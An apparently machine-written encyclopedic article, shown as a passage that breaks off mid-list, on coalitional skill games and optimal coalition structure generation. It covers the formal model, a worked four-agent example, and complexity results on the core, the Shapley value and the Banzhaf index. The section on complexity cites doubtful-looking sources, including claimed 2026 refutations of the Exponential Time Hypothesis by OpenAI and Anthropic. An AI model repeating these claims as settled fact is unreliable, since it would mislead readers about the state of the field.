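# Coalitional skill games and coalition structure generation for agents with different capabilities

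## Agents, skills, coalitions and partitions: the background

A coalitional skill game, or skill game for short, is a mathematical model of cooperation among agents with different capabilities. Each agent has certain skills, each task requires certain skills, and a group earns the value of every task for which its members together have the required skills. Coalition structure generation is the problem of dividing all the agents into separate groups to maximize their total earnings. Both subjects belong to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might share the proceeds. Most of the researchers who study them are computer scientists, and much of the literature concerns how much computation the problems require.

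An agent can be a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Bachrach, Meir and colleagues (2010), in *Coalitional Structure Generation in Skill Games*, describe rescuers in a disaster zone. A firefighter, a medic and a stretcher-carrier together have the skills to bring someone out of a burning room, but each can be in only one place at a time. The organiser must choose the teams that will rescue the most people.

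### Where the two ideas came from

The idea of agents splitting into several teams that work side by side predates the computer science research on it. Bachrach and colleagues credit it to a 1974 paper by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1998) gave the search for the best split its present form in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, whose journal version appeared in 1999. They had in mind software negotiators that would help small firms form short-lived alliances to fill orders too large for any single firm. Earlier research had concentrated on games in which a single group of all the agents is always best, so there is no need to search for a partition. Sandholm and colleagues studied games in which that group is not always best.

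Sandholm and his colleagues were not the first to write algorithms for forming coalitions. In their 2015 survey, *Coalition Structure Generation*, Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues credit Shehory and Kraus, Ketchpel, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein with the first ones. The 1998 paper added a guaranteed limit on how far the best partition found so far can fall short of the true best when the search stops early. Sandholm also helped design a recent search algorithm for large numbers of agents, presented in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025).

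Skill games came ten years after the partition problem. In *Coalitional Skill Games*, Bachrach and Rosenschein (2008) wanted a model simple enough to compute with but rich enough to describe real situations. In one of their examples, mobile-phone companies have transmitters that cover overlapping areas, and the profit of companies that join forces depends on which clients their transmitters reach between them. The paper asked which members of a single group matter and how the group should divide its gains. A journal version, *Computing cooperative solution concepts in coalitional skill games*, appeared in 2013. By then, a 2010 paper by Bachrach and colleagues had joined the two lines of work by looking for the best partition of the agents in a skill game.

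### The formal model

A skill game has n agents, k skills and m tasks. Agent aᵢ has a set of skills S(aᵢ), and task tⱼ requires a set of skills S(tⱼ). A coalition C is any non-empty group of agents. Its skill set S(C) is the union of its members' skills, so a coalition has a skill if at least one member has it. The coalition can perform task tⱼ when S(C) contains every skill in S(tⱼ), and T(C) is the set of tasks it can perform.

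A task value function u then puts a number on every set of tasks, and the value of a coalition is

v(C) = u(T(C)).

The rule v is the game's characteristic function, which in cooperative game theory can be any rule that assigns a value to each coalition. In a skill game, a coalition's agents determine its skills, its skills determine which tasks it can perform, and those tasks determine its value.

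Writing out u in full takes 2ᵐ numbers, one for each set of the m tasks, so Bachrach and Rosenschein define restricted versions with short descriptions. In a weighted-task skill game, each task has a weight, and a coalition earns the sum of the weights of the tasks it can perform. If every weight is 1, this sum is the number of tasks. A single-task skill game has one task, and a coalition earns 1 if it has all the skills the task requires and 0 otherwise. In threshold versions, a coalition earns 1 if the number or total weight of the tasks it can perform is high enough.

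Bachrach and colleagues prove that the weighted version can express any characteristic function, provided that weights may be negative. For example, two agents might earn 3 and 4 alone but only 5 together, because working together takes time. To represent this, each agent is given a skill the other lacks, and there are three tasks: one worth 3 that needs the first agent's skill, one worth 4 that needs the second agent's skill, and one worth −2 that needs both. The pair performs all three tasks and earns 5. The same construction works for any number of agents, one coalition at a time from the smallest up, but it can require as many tasks as there are coalitions, so the model saves effort only where a few tasks and skills explain what teams can earn.

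A coalition structure, or partition, divides all the agents into coalitions so that each agent is in exactly one. Its value is the sum of the values of its coalitions, and coalition structure generation means finding a partition with the highest value. Sandholm and colleagues describe this as one of three activities in coalition formation: the agents choose a partition, each coalition works out how best to use its members, and each coalition divides its earnings. The activities interact, since the coalition an agent wants to join depends on the share it expects there. Dividing the earnings fairly, or so that nobody wants to leave, is a large subject of its own.

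### An example with four agents

Suppose there are three skills: coding, retrieval and verification. Agent a1 can code. Agent a2 can code and retrieve. Agent a3 can verify, and a4 can retrieve and verify. Three tasks are on offer:

- a task that needs coding and verification, worth 5;
- a task that needs only retrieval, worth 2;
- a task that needs all three skills, worth 4.

This is a weighted-task skill game in which four agents can form 15 coalitions. The pairs {a1,a4}, {a2,a3} and {a2,a4}, every group of three, and the full group cover all three skills, so these eight coalitions each earn 5 + 2 + 4 = 11. The pair {a1,a3} has coding and verification but no retrieval, and earns 5. The coalitions {a2}, {a4}, {a1,a2} and {a3,a4} can complete only the retrieval task, and each earns 2. Alone, a1 and a3 earn nothing.

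There are also 15 partitions.

| Partition | Coalition values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| {a1,a4}, {a2,a3} | 11 + 11 | 22 |
| {a1,a3}, {a2,a4} | 5 + 11 | 16 |
| {a1,a4}, {a2}, {a3} | 11 + 2 + 0 | 13 |
| {a2,a3}, {a1}, {a4} | 11 + 0 + 2 | 13 |
| {a1,a3,a4}, {a2} | 11 + 2 | 13 |
| {a1,a2,a3}, {a4} | 11 + 2 | 13 |
| {a2,a4}, {a1}, {a3} | 11 + 0 + 0 | 11 |
| {a2,a3,a4}, {a1} | 11 + 0 | 11 |
| {a1,a2,a4}, {a3} | 11 + 0 | 11 |
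| {a1,a2,a3,a4} | 11 | 11 |
| {a1,a3}, {a2}, {a4} | 5 + 2 + 2 | 9 |
| {a1,a2}, {a3}, {a4} | 2 + 0 + 2 | 4 |
| {a3,a4}, {a1}, {a2} | 2 + 0 + 2 | 4 |
| {a1,a2}, {a3,a4} | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| {a1}, {a2}, {a3}, {a4} | 0 + 2 + 0 + 2 | 4 |

The best partition pairs each single-skill agent with the two-skill agent who has the skills it lacks. Choosing strong coalitions one at a time can miss this partition. The pair {a2,a4} earns 11, as much as any coalition in the game, but a1 and a3 can then add at most 5.

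### Why splitting can beat merging

Every skill game is monotone, which means that adding agents to a coalition never lowers its value. Bachrach and Rosenschein's proof takes one line: more agents bring more skills, more skills open more tasks, and u never falls when the set of tasks grows, because a team can always leave a task undone. (The argument needs that last condition, so the negative weights above break it.)

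A monotone game need not be superadditive. A game is superadditive when merging two disjoint coalitions never lowers their total value, and in such a game the full group is always a best partition. The example game is not superadditive, since {a1,a4} and {a2,a3} earn 22 as separate coalitions but 11 as one. This happens because each coalition earns the weight of every task it covers, even if another coalition covers the same task. In a weighted-task skill game, merging A and B loses the weight of every task that both could already perform, since that task is now counted once instead of twice. It gains the weight of every task that they can perform together but neither can perform alone. Merging a1 with a3 raises the total because they have no tasks in common and can now perform the task worth 5. Merging {a1,a4} with {a2,a3} lowers it by 11 because both coalitions can already perform all three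 tasks.

Counting a task's value once for each team that can complete it is reasonable when the task stands for a kind of job that comes in many copies, as in the rescue example, where two complete teams can save two people. For a job that exists only once, such as repairing one particular fault, the model overstates what several teams can earn.

Sandholm and colleagues give other reasons why a game may not be superadditive. Merging can require more communication, risk antitrust penalties, make planning harder, and leave a large group too little time to coordinate before a deadline. They offer these as objections to the traditional view that almost every game is superadditive because, at worst, the members of a merged group can carry on as they did before. The basic skill game includes none of these drawbacks. Splitting raises total value in that game only because separate coalitions can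 each be paid for the same task, so a modeller who thinks large teams are clumsy has to represent that separately.

### How quickly the choices multiply

With n agents there are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, since each agent is either in or out and the empty group does not count. The number of partitions is the Bell number of n, and it grows much faster. Sandholm and colleagues give a recurrence for it. Let P(n, i) be the number of ways to divide n agents into exactly i coalitions. The last agent either joins one of i coalitions that the others have formed or starts a new one alone, so

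P(n, i) = i × P(n − 1, i) + P(n − 1, i − 1).

For four agents this gives 15 partitions: 1 with one coalition, 7 with two, 6 with three and 1 with four. The number of coalitions is also 15, but the two counts are not equal in general.

| Agents | Coalitions | Partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1,382,958,545 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 5 × 10¹³ |
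| 25 | 33,554,431 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

In 1998 Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit for checking every partition at about 15 agents. A computer that checked a billion partitions a second would need a little over 14 hours for 20 agents and about 147 years for 25. Exact search algorithms exploit the fact that there are far fewer coalitions than partitions. They can look at the value of every coalition without visiting every partition.

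### What "hard" means

Results about skill games use the terms of computational complexity, which classifies problems by how the work grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. A computer can find v(C) in a weighted-task skill game in polynomial time by pooling the members' skills, checking each task against the pool and adding up the weights of the tasks they can complete.

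A plain list of coalition values for 20 agents has more than a million entries. A weighted-task skill game with the same number of agents, three skills and three tasks needs only 69 yes-or-no entries and three weights. A running time polynomial in the input size is therefore a much stronger guarantee when the input is the short description than when it is the full list.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*, illustrate this with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a finished grid takes seconds. The question "Does some partition earn at least 20?" is in NP, because anyone who proposes {a1,a4}, {a2,a3} can show with a short sum that it does. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for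 it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Researchers usually prove hardness by reduction, which means showing how to rewrite any instance of a problem already known to be hard as, say, a skill game, so that solving the game would solve the original problem. The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly.

Finding one coalition that covers every skill is trivial, because if any coalition does, the full group does. Counting all such coalitions can be harder. In the example, 8 of the 15 coalitions cover every skill, but Bachrach and Rosenschein prove that the general counting problem is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp P complete"), which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

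A hard problem may be easy when some feature of the input is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(p) × g(n), where p measures that feature, f can grow arbitrarily fast, and g is a polynomial in the input length n. Bachrach and colleagues contrast this with running times like nᵖ, which are also polynomial for each fixed p but of little practical use. When p = 10 and n = 1,000, 2ᵖ × n is about a million steps, while nᵖ is 10³⁰.

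As of early December 2026, nobody had proved that NP-hard problems lack polynomial-time algorithms, so the P versus NP question was still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that tens of thousands of problems, including the search for a large group of mutual friends in a social network, either all have a fast method or all lack one. Most experts expect that they all lack one. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96%.

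The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about making a logical formula true, needs time exponential in its number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lower bounds on running time that rest on the hypothesis have lost their support, but proofs of NP-hardness never used it and still stand. There is no practical effect for now, since Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

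### Standing assumptions

The basic model rests on four assumptions. The first is that value is transferable, meaning that a coalition earns a single pot, in money or something like it, that its members can divide as they please. Rahwan and colleagues contrast this with games in which each member receives a fixed reward and cannot transfer any of it.

In the basic model, each agent also belongs to exactly one coalition, so a2 cannot help a3 in the morning and a4 in the afternoon. Researchers have studied agents who divide themselves among several teams.

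The model assumes that coalitions do not affect one another, so {a1,a4} earns 11 whatever a2 and a3 do. Sandholm and colleagues note that real teams can get in each other's way when they share a scarce resource or have conflicting goals, and can help each other when their goals partly overlap. Without the assumption, a coalition would need a separate value for every way the other agents could arrange themselves, which already means five values for {a1} in the example. Rahwan and colleagues point out that if those values follow no pattern, finding the best partition requires checking every one.

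Finally, the model assumes that everyone knows which skills each agent has, and that an agent either has a skill or lacks it. It can't represent an agent who codes badly, a task that needs two coders, or agents who misreport their skills or identities. Bachrach and Rosenschein discuss earlier work on misreporting in a similar model that pays agents by the Shapley value, which is an agent's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the agents could join. In that model, an agent can sometimes earn more by splitting its skills among several false names.

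## What has been proved about value, power and payment in skill games

Bachrach and Rosenschein studied five versions of the skill game. For each, they asked which agents a group cannot do without, which agents add nothing, how the group can pay its members so that nobody wants to leave, and how much influence each member has. The answers depend heavily on how the game assigns value to completed tasks.

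### Five versions of the game, and what they can express

A single-task game is a task-count game with one task, and a task-count game is a weighted-task game in which every weight is 1. Task-count and weighted-task games each have a threshold version, and a single-task game is also a threshold game whose threshold is one task. A proof that a problem is hard for single-task games therefore applies to all five types of game, while a fast method for weighted-task games also works for task-count and single-task games.

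Threshold games include weighted voting games as a special case. Each agent has a skill no other agent has, and a task that needs only that skill has a weight equal to the agent's votes. A coalition wins when its votes pass the quota.

To express any characteristic function v with positive and negative weights, Bachrach and colleagues give each agent a private skill and each coalition C a task that requires exactly the skills of C's members. A group can complete this task only if it contains all of C. Working from the smallest coalitions up, they set the weight of C's task to

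w(C) = v(C) − the sum of w(C′) over all smaller coalitions C′ inside C.

C can complete only its own task and the tasks of the coalitions inside it, so it earns exactly v(C). Tasks that come later in the process need agents from outside C, so they do not change its value.

Game theorists called these weights Harsanyi dividends long before skill games were introduced. A coalition's dividend is its value minus the dividends of all smaller coalitions within it. In the four-agent example, the dividend of {a1,a4} is 9, because the pair earns 11 and a4 alone earns 2. The dividend of {a1,a2,a4} is −9. Eleven of the 15 dividends are nonzero, so this construction needs 11 tasks, while the original description of the game needs only three.

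The construction can use far more tasks than a game needs. If every coalition earns 1, whatever its size, the construction creates one task per coalition, with weight 1 if the coalition has an odd number of members and −1 if it has an even number. That makes 1,048,575 tasks for 20 agents, but a single task requiring one skill that every agent has expresses the same game.

Almost every game, though, needs as many tasks as there are nonempty coalitions, which is 2ⁿ − 1 for n agents. A task affects coalition values only through its weight and the set of coalitions that can complete it, and there are finitely many such sets. Once a modeller has chosen these sets for m tasks, the coalition values depend linearly on the m weights, so they lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. The space of all games has 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions, and finitely many of these subspaces cannot fill it unless m is at least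 2ⁿ − 1. The skill-game description is therefore useful only for the exceptional games that have structure.

Later models relax the assumption that a skill is either present or absent. *It's Not Whom You Know* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Gatina, 2019) allows a task to require several copies of a skill, such as two welders and an electrician. *An Efficient Vector-Based Representation for Coalitional Games* (Tran-Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) gives each agent a level in every skill and each goal a minimum level.

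### Essential agents and useless ones

A veto agent belongs to every coalition that earns anything. Adding agents never lowers a coalition's value, so to test whether an agent is a veto agent, it is enough to check whether all the other agents together earn anything. In a single-task game, the veto agents are those who alone hold some required skill. The four-agent example has no veto agents, because any three agents earn 11.

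A dummy agent never raises the value of any coalition it joins. Testing this directly means checking all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions without the agent, including the empty one, but Bachrach and Rosenschein found a shortcut for single-task games. If an agent turns some coalition from failure to success, that coalition lacked a required skill s that the agent has. The group of all agents who lack s includes that coalition, so it too has every required skill the agent lacks, and the agent also turns it from failure to success. It is therefore enough to check, for each of the agent's skills, whether the agent does this for the group of all agents who lack that skill. For the task worth 4 in the example, the agents without coding are a3 and a4. Together they have retrieval and verification, so a1 is not a dummy.

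In a weighted-task game with positive weights, an agent is a dummy exactly when it is a dummy for every task taken alone. If adding an agent lets some coalition complete a task, that coalition's total rises, because adding an agent never stops a coalition from completing its other tasks.

That reasoning fails once a threshold comes in, because an agent can add a task to many coalitions without ever carrying one over the line. Bachrach and Rosenschein proved that testing for a dummy agent is then co-NP-complete, by a reduction from 3-SAT. Given a formula with m clauses, they build a game with these parts:

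- for each variable p, one skill that stands for "p is true" and another for "p is false";
- for each clause, one skill and one task that needs only that skill;
- for each clause, three agents, one per literal, each with the clause's skill and the skill that stands for its literal;
- for each variable, m + 1 identical tasks that need both the "true" skill and the "false" skill.

A coalition that contains both skills of some variable completes at least m + 1 tasks. A coalition that completes exactly m tasks therefore contains no contradiction and covers every clause, so its members' literals give an assignment that makes the formula true. Conversely, any such assignment yields a coalition that completes exactly m tasks. The last step adds an agent whose private skill completes one more task, and sets the threshold at m + 1. This agent turns some losing coalition into a winning one exactly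 when the formula can be satisfied.

### When no group wants to leave

Suppose the full group forms and divides its earnings, v(full group), among its members. A coalition blocks the division if its members together receive less than they could earn together by working without the rest of the group. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition blocks, and it can be empty.

In simple games, where a coalition earns either 1 or 0, Bachrach and Rosenschein show that the core consists of every way to divide the 1 among the veto agents, who are the agents that belong to every winning coalition. If there are no veto agents, the core is empty. An agent without a veto can't receive anything in the core, because the other agents would then share less than 1, and some coalition among them could earn 1 by leaving. If the veto agents receive everything, no coalition can gain by leaving, because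 every winning coalition contains all of them and already receives the full 1. This makes the core easy to compute in single-task games and in both threshold versions.

Under this rule, agents are paid for having scarce skills, regardless of how many skills they have. If the only task is the one that needs all three skills, its value is 1, and a2 can no longer code, then a1 is the only coder. The core gives a1 everything, although a1 has one skill and a4 has two. The Shapley value, by contrast, gives 7/12 to a1, 1/4 to a4 and 1/12 each to a2 and a3.

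In a weighted-task game, the core can be empty even when the tasks are worth a lot. Bachrach and Rosenschein give a quick sufficient test, which is that no agent is the only holder of a required skill. The remaining agents can then complete every task after any single agent leaves, so they block any division that pays that agent anything. Since this applies to every agent, nobody can be paid, and the core is empty. The four-agent example passes this test. More directly, {a1,a4} and {a2,a3} can each earn 11, while the full group has only 11 to divide.

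Deciding whether the core is empty is harder in general. Bachrach and Rosenschein used a result by Enrico Malizia and colleagues to show that deciding whether the core is non-empty is in co-NP. When the core is empty, at most n coalitions are enough to prove it, because their demands cannot all be met. In the example, two are enough. The 2008 paper left open whether the problem is also co-NP-hard for weighted-task games.

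A construction that Bachrach and colleagues published in 2010 for another purpose settles this. It starts with a network whose points are agents and whose links carry positive or negative numbers. Each positive link becomes a task with that number as its weight, and the task needs two skills, one private to each of the two agents. Each negative link becomes a task that needs a single skill, which only the two agents have. Its weight is the link's number without the minus sign, so all the weights are positive. A coalition's value equals a fixed amount for each member plus the numbers on all links between its members, because two agents joined by a negative link earn that task's weight only once if they are in the same coalition, but once each if they are in different ones.

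Suppose each agent is paid its fixed amount plus half the sum of the numbers on its links. Each coalition then receives its own value plus half the total on the links that connect it to outsiders. If every way of cutting the network in two has a total of at least zero, no coalition can gain by leaving. If some cut has a negative total, its two sides earn more apart than together, so no division of the full group's earnings can satisfy both and the core is empty. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that detecting a negative cut is NP-complete. Deciding whether the core is non-empty is therefore co-NP-complete for weighted-task games, even if no task needs more than two skills and no skill has more than two holders.

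These results depend on the game having a short description. In *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set*, Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008) study three notions of a satisfactory division for compactly described games. They point out that the complexity questions become artificially trivial when the input lists every coalition's value.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computing Shapley Values, Manipulating Value Division Schemes, and Checking Core Membership*, proved that, in games that break up into many small tasks, deciding whether some coalition would gain by leaving is NP-complete. They suggest that this hardness may keep a group together, because nobody can find the profitable breakaway. This protection is weak because NP-completeness concerns the worst case, a group of 15 agents has only 32,767 coalitions to check, and a breakaway needs only one coalition that happens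 to notice its opportunity.

When the core is empty, the least core can be used instead. It contains the divisions for which the largest gain any coalition could make by leaving is as small as possible. In the example that gain is 5.5, because {a1,a4} and {a2,a3} could earn 22 in total and the full group can pay them only 11. Paying every agent 2.75 achieves this minimum.

The nucleolus is a single division inside the least core. It minimises the largest possible gain, then the next largest, and so on. In the example, it gives 11/6 to a1 and a3 and 11/3 to a2 and a4. *The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games* (2015) cites results by Osborne and by Elkind and colleagues that, in a simple game with veto agents, the nucleolus splits the value of 1 equally among those agents.

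Bachrach and Rosenschein left the complexity of the least core and the nucleolus open in 2008. Their 2013 journal version with David Parkes, *Computing cooperative solution concepts in coalitional skill games*, addresses the concepts related to the core. One obstacle arises even with a single task. Calculating how much the most dissatisfied coalition could gain under a given division requires finding the lowest-paid group that covers every skill, which is the NP-hard weighted set cover problem.

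### Average contributions: the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index

The core can be empty, or it can contain many divisions. The Shapley value, each agent's average marginal contribution, always picks exactly one:

Sh(i) = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [v(agents before i, plus i) − v(agents before i)].

Conitzer and Sandholm use the fact that an agent's Shapley value in a weighted-task game is the sum of its Shapley values in the separate games for each task. This makes the four-agent example easy to work out by hand.

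Two agents can code and two can verify, so all four have equal positions in the task worth 5 and each gets 5/4. Only a2 and a4 can retrieve. Whichever of them joins first completes the task worth 2, so each gets 1. For the task worth 4, a1 completes the task if and only if it joins after a4 and before a2. This happens in 4 of the 24 orders, so a1 gets a sixth of 4, or 2/3. By symmetry a3 also gets 2/3, and a2 and a4 share the rest equally.

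| Agent | Task worth 5 | Task worth 2 | Task worth 4 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 5/4 | 0 | 2/3 | 23/12 ≈ 1.92 |
| a2 | 5/4 | 1 | 4/3 | 43/12 ≈ 3.58 |
| a3 | 5/4 | 0 | 2/3 | 23/12 ≈ 1.92 |
| a4 | 5/4 | 1 | 4/3 | 43/12 ≈ 3.58 |

The total is 11, as it must be. The dividends give the same answer, because each coalition's dividend is split equally among its members.

The Banzhaf index, designed for simple games, ignores the order in which agents arrive. An agent is critical in a winning coalition if the coalition fails without it, and its index is the share of all coalitions containing it in which it is critical. Suppose the only task is the one that needs all three skills, and it pays 1. Agents a1 and a3 are each critical in 2 of their 8 coalitions, so each has an index of 1/4, compared with a Shapley value of 1/6. Agents a2 and a4 are each critical in 4 of their 8, so each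 has an index of 1/2, compared with a Shapley value of 1/3. The four indices add up to 1.5, more than the 1 earned, so the index measures influence but does not directly divide the earnings.

Bachrach and Rosenschein proved that computing the Banzhaf index is #P-complete even in single-task games. They start from the problem of counting set covers, which are selections from a list of sets that together contain every element. Each set becomes an agent and each element a required skill. One extra agent has an additional required skill that no other agent has. This agent is critical exactly when the others in its coalition cover all the original skills, so its index is the number of covers divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of sets. Computing the index is therefore at least as hard as counting the covers.

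The proof that counting covers is #P-complete first reduces the problem to counting cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. It then builds larger networks from copies of the original. With r copies, each clique of i points becomes r!/(r − i)! cliques, so the totals for r = 2, 3 and so on determine the number of cliques of each size in the original.

In 2008 Bachrach and Rosenschein showed only that computing the Shapley value is NP-hard in threshold games, which follows because an agent in these games is a dummy exactly when its Shapley value is 0. Istrate and colleagues credit Haris Aziz's 2009 doctoral thesis with the proof that computing the Shapley value in skill games is #P-complete.

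A small change to the Banzhaf argument shows why one task is enough for this. Add j more agents, each with a new required skill of its own. The original extra agent now completes the task only if it arrives after all j of them and after some covering group of the original n agents. Each covering group with s members adds (s + j)! × (n − s)!/(n + j + 1)! to the extra agent's Shapley value. Repeating the calculation for j = 0, 1, …, n gives n + 1 independent linear equations, and solving them gives the number of covering groups of each size. A fast method for computing the Shapley value would therefore also give a fast way to count covers.

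Conitzer and Sandholm's method for computing an agent's value is fast if each task concerns only a few agents, because the calculation for each task can ignore all other agents. With 100 agents and 50 tasks that concern 8 agents each, it needs about 50 × 2⁸ = 12,800 steps per agent, while a direct calculation would run through 2⁹⁹ coalitions.

Istrate and colleagues proved that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of skills that the largest task requires. For a task with k skills, an algorithm needs only a group's size and which of the 2ᵏ possible sets of those skills it covers, and it can count the groups of each kind without listing them. Their result also applies to the Banzhaf index and similar averages. But finding the best partition stays NP-complete even when no task needs more than two skills.

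A group can avoid averaging over all orders by drawing one order at random and paying each agent what it adds in that order. The expected payment is then the Shapley value, but an agent who controls the order can profit from it. In the example, a1 receives 9 if a4 is the only agent there before it and nothing if it joins last. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proposed that every agent submit an encrypted order, so that the group can combine them into one that no agent controls. Conitzer and Sandholm warned that an agent might swap its decryption key after seeing the others' orders. They proved that finding the most profitable position is NP-complete even when each task concerns only three agents, and proposed relying on that difficulty to deter manipulation. As before, worst-case hardness does not guarantee that the problem is hard for a particular group.

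With the later results added, the picture for games with positive weights is as follows.

| Question | Single-task | Task-count | Weighted-task | Threshold versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a coalition earn? | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Does an agent have a veto? | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Is an agent a dummy? | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
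| Is the core non-empty? | polynomial | in co-NP | co-NP-complete | polynomial |
| What is an agent's Shapley value? | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| What is an agent's Banzhaf index? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Thresholds make dummy agents harder to detect and the core easier to find, so no version is simplest for every purpose.

### Paying agents who work in separate teams

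So far the full group has formed and had 11 to divide. The best partition of the example earns 22, which leaves more for everyone. Suppose {a1,a4} and {a2,a3} form, and the payments to a1, a2, a3 and a4 are 5, 6, 5 and 6. Each team pays out exactly what it earns, and no group can gain by leaving. The pair {a2,a4} could earn 11 but already receives 12, and {a1,a3} could earn 5 but receives 10. Each of the other pairs could earn only 2, and no agent could earn more than 2 alone. Every group of three could earn 11 and receives at least 16.

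Other payments are also stable. If a1 receives x and a4 receives 11 − x, while a3 receives y and a2 receives 11 − y, the division is stable whenever x and y both lie between 0 and 9 and their sum lies between 5 and 11. The Shapley value inside each team gives 4.5 each to a1 and a3 and 6.5 each to a2 and a4, which meets these conditions.

*Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın, 2026) distinguishes this strong form of stability from a weaker one. In the coalition structure core, no group of agents can earn more than its members receive, even if they come from different teams. The weaker form applies this condition only to groups within a single team, so it prevents teams from breaking up but does not prevent members of different teams from joining forces.

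Only an optimal partition can satisfy the strong form. Suppose a partition P and its payments are stable against every group, and let Q be any other partition. Under P's payments, the members of each coalition in Q together receive at least the value that coalition could earn, so all the agents together receive at least Q's value. Their total payment is exactly P's value, so P is worth at least as much as Q.

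The weaker form gives no such guarantee. If a1 teams up with a3 and a2 with a4, the teams earn 16 in total. If each team splits its earnings equally, no member can do better alone. But a1 receives 2.5 and a4 receives 5.5, and together they could earn 11.

An optimal partition does not guarantee stable payments either. For example, if a task worth 1 needs three skills and three agents each have a different two of them, any two agents can complete it. Payments are stable only if each pair receives at least 1. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so the payments would have to total at least 1.5, but no partition earns more than 1. An agent who is left out or underpaid can therefore always offer one of the others a better deal. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in a test game about pooled budgets, where merging everyone was optimal but no division of the proceeds was stable.

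*The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games* connects the strong form to the ordinary core through the superadditive cover, a game in which each group is worth the most it can earn by splitting into teams. In the example, the full group is worth 22 in this game. Payments that give every group at least its value in the original game also do so in the cover, because each team in a group's best split already receives at least its value. Stable payments for separate teams therefore exist exactly when the superadditive cover has a non-empty core. No team subsidises another, because each receives at least its value and the payments add up to the teams' total value, so each receives exactly its value.

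### False names, collusion and hidden skills

All these rules take the list of agents and their skills as given, but on the internet one participant can pose as several. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) gives an example with one task worth 1 that needs skills a, b and c. Agent 1 has a, and agent 2 has b and c. Neither can complete the task alone, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If agent 2 registers as two agents, one with b and one with c, there appear to be three indispensable agents, so each gets 1/3 and agent 2 collects 2/3. The nucleolus can be manipulated in the same way.

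The example proves that no payment rule can treat identical positions equally, pay out all the earnings and prevent agents from gaining by using false names. The first two conditions require payments of 1/2 each when there are two names and 1/3 each when there are three, so an agent who splits into two names raises its total from 1/2 to 2/3.

Splitting can reduce an agent's total payment. Suppose a2 in the four-agent example registers once as a coder and once as a retriever. Under the Shapley value, its two names together receive 211/60, slightly less than the 215/60 it would get under its own name. Its shares for the tasks worth 5 and 2 stay the same, but its share for the task worth 4 falls. As one agent, a2 could complete that task with a3 alone. Each of its halves needs more partners, and a1 or a4 can replace it.

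Several agents can also pose as one to raise their joint payment. Yokoo and colleagues take a task worth 1 that needs skill a together with either b or c, each held by a different agent. The Shapley value gives 2/3 to the agent with a and 1/6 to each of the others. The core gives everything to the agent with a, because the other two can replace each other. If those two register as a single agent with both skills, they no longer compete, and their joint payment rises to 1/2 under either the Shapley value or the nucleolus.

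Paying skills instead of agents removes both tricks. The rule treats every reported skill as a separate player and gives each agent the sum of its skills' payments, so it doesn't matter who registers which skill. But this gives agents a reason to hide skills. In the task that needs a together with b or c, an agent with both b and c receives 1/3 under the Shapley value. If it hides c, then b becomes indispensable and the agent receives 1/2.

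Yokoo and colleagues therefore proposed the anonymity-proof core, whose payments depend only on the reported skills and give nobody a reason to split, merge or hide. They also relaxed some of its conditions to define the least anonymity-proof core, which always exists. Their model assumes that agents cannot claim skills they lack, because they would be found out when the work begins. This is reasonable for a skill such as piloting a plane, but much less so where poor work is hard to recognise. *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2006) added an anonymity-proof nucleolus, which always exists, is unique and gives the same amount to skills that play the same role. *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) introduced a version of the Shapley value for open environments.

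## What has been proved about dividing skilled agents into the best teams

Only an optimal partition can have payments that no group of agents could improve on by leaving, so it matters how hard an optimal partition is to find. Bachrach and colleagues ask whether some partition of a given skill game earns at least r. For weighted-task games, this problem is in NP, and they prove that it is NP-hard even when there is only one task, and also when there can be more tasks but none needs more than two skills.

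### Two teams for one task

In a single-task game, a partition earns 1 for each team that has all the required skills. If the task is possible, the full group earns 1, so the first nontrivial question is whether the agents can form two such teams.

Bachrach and colleagues start from set splitting, an NP-complete problem in Garey and Johnson's 1979 catalogue of hard problems. Given some elements and a list of subsets of them, the problem asks whether there is a way to sort the elements into two piles so that every subset has at least one element in each pile. The translation into a skill game takes four steps:

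1. Each element becomes an agent.
2. Each subset becomes a skill, and the agents who have it are the subset's elements.
3. The only task requires every skill.
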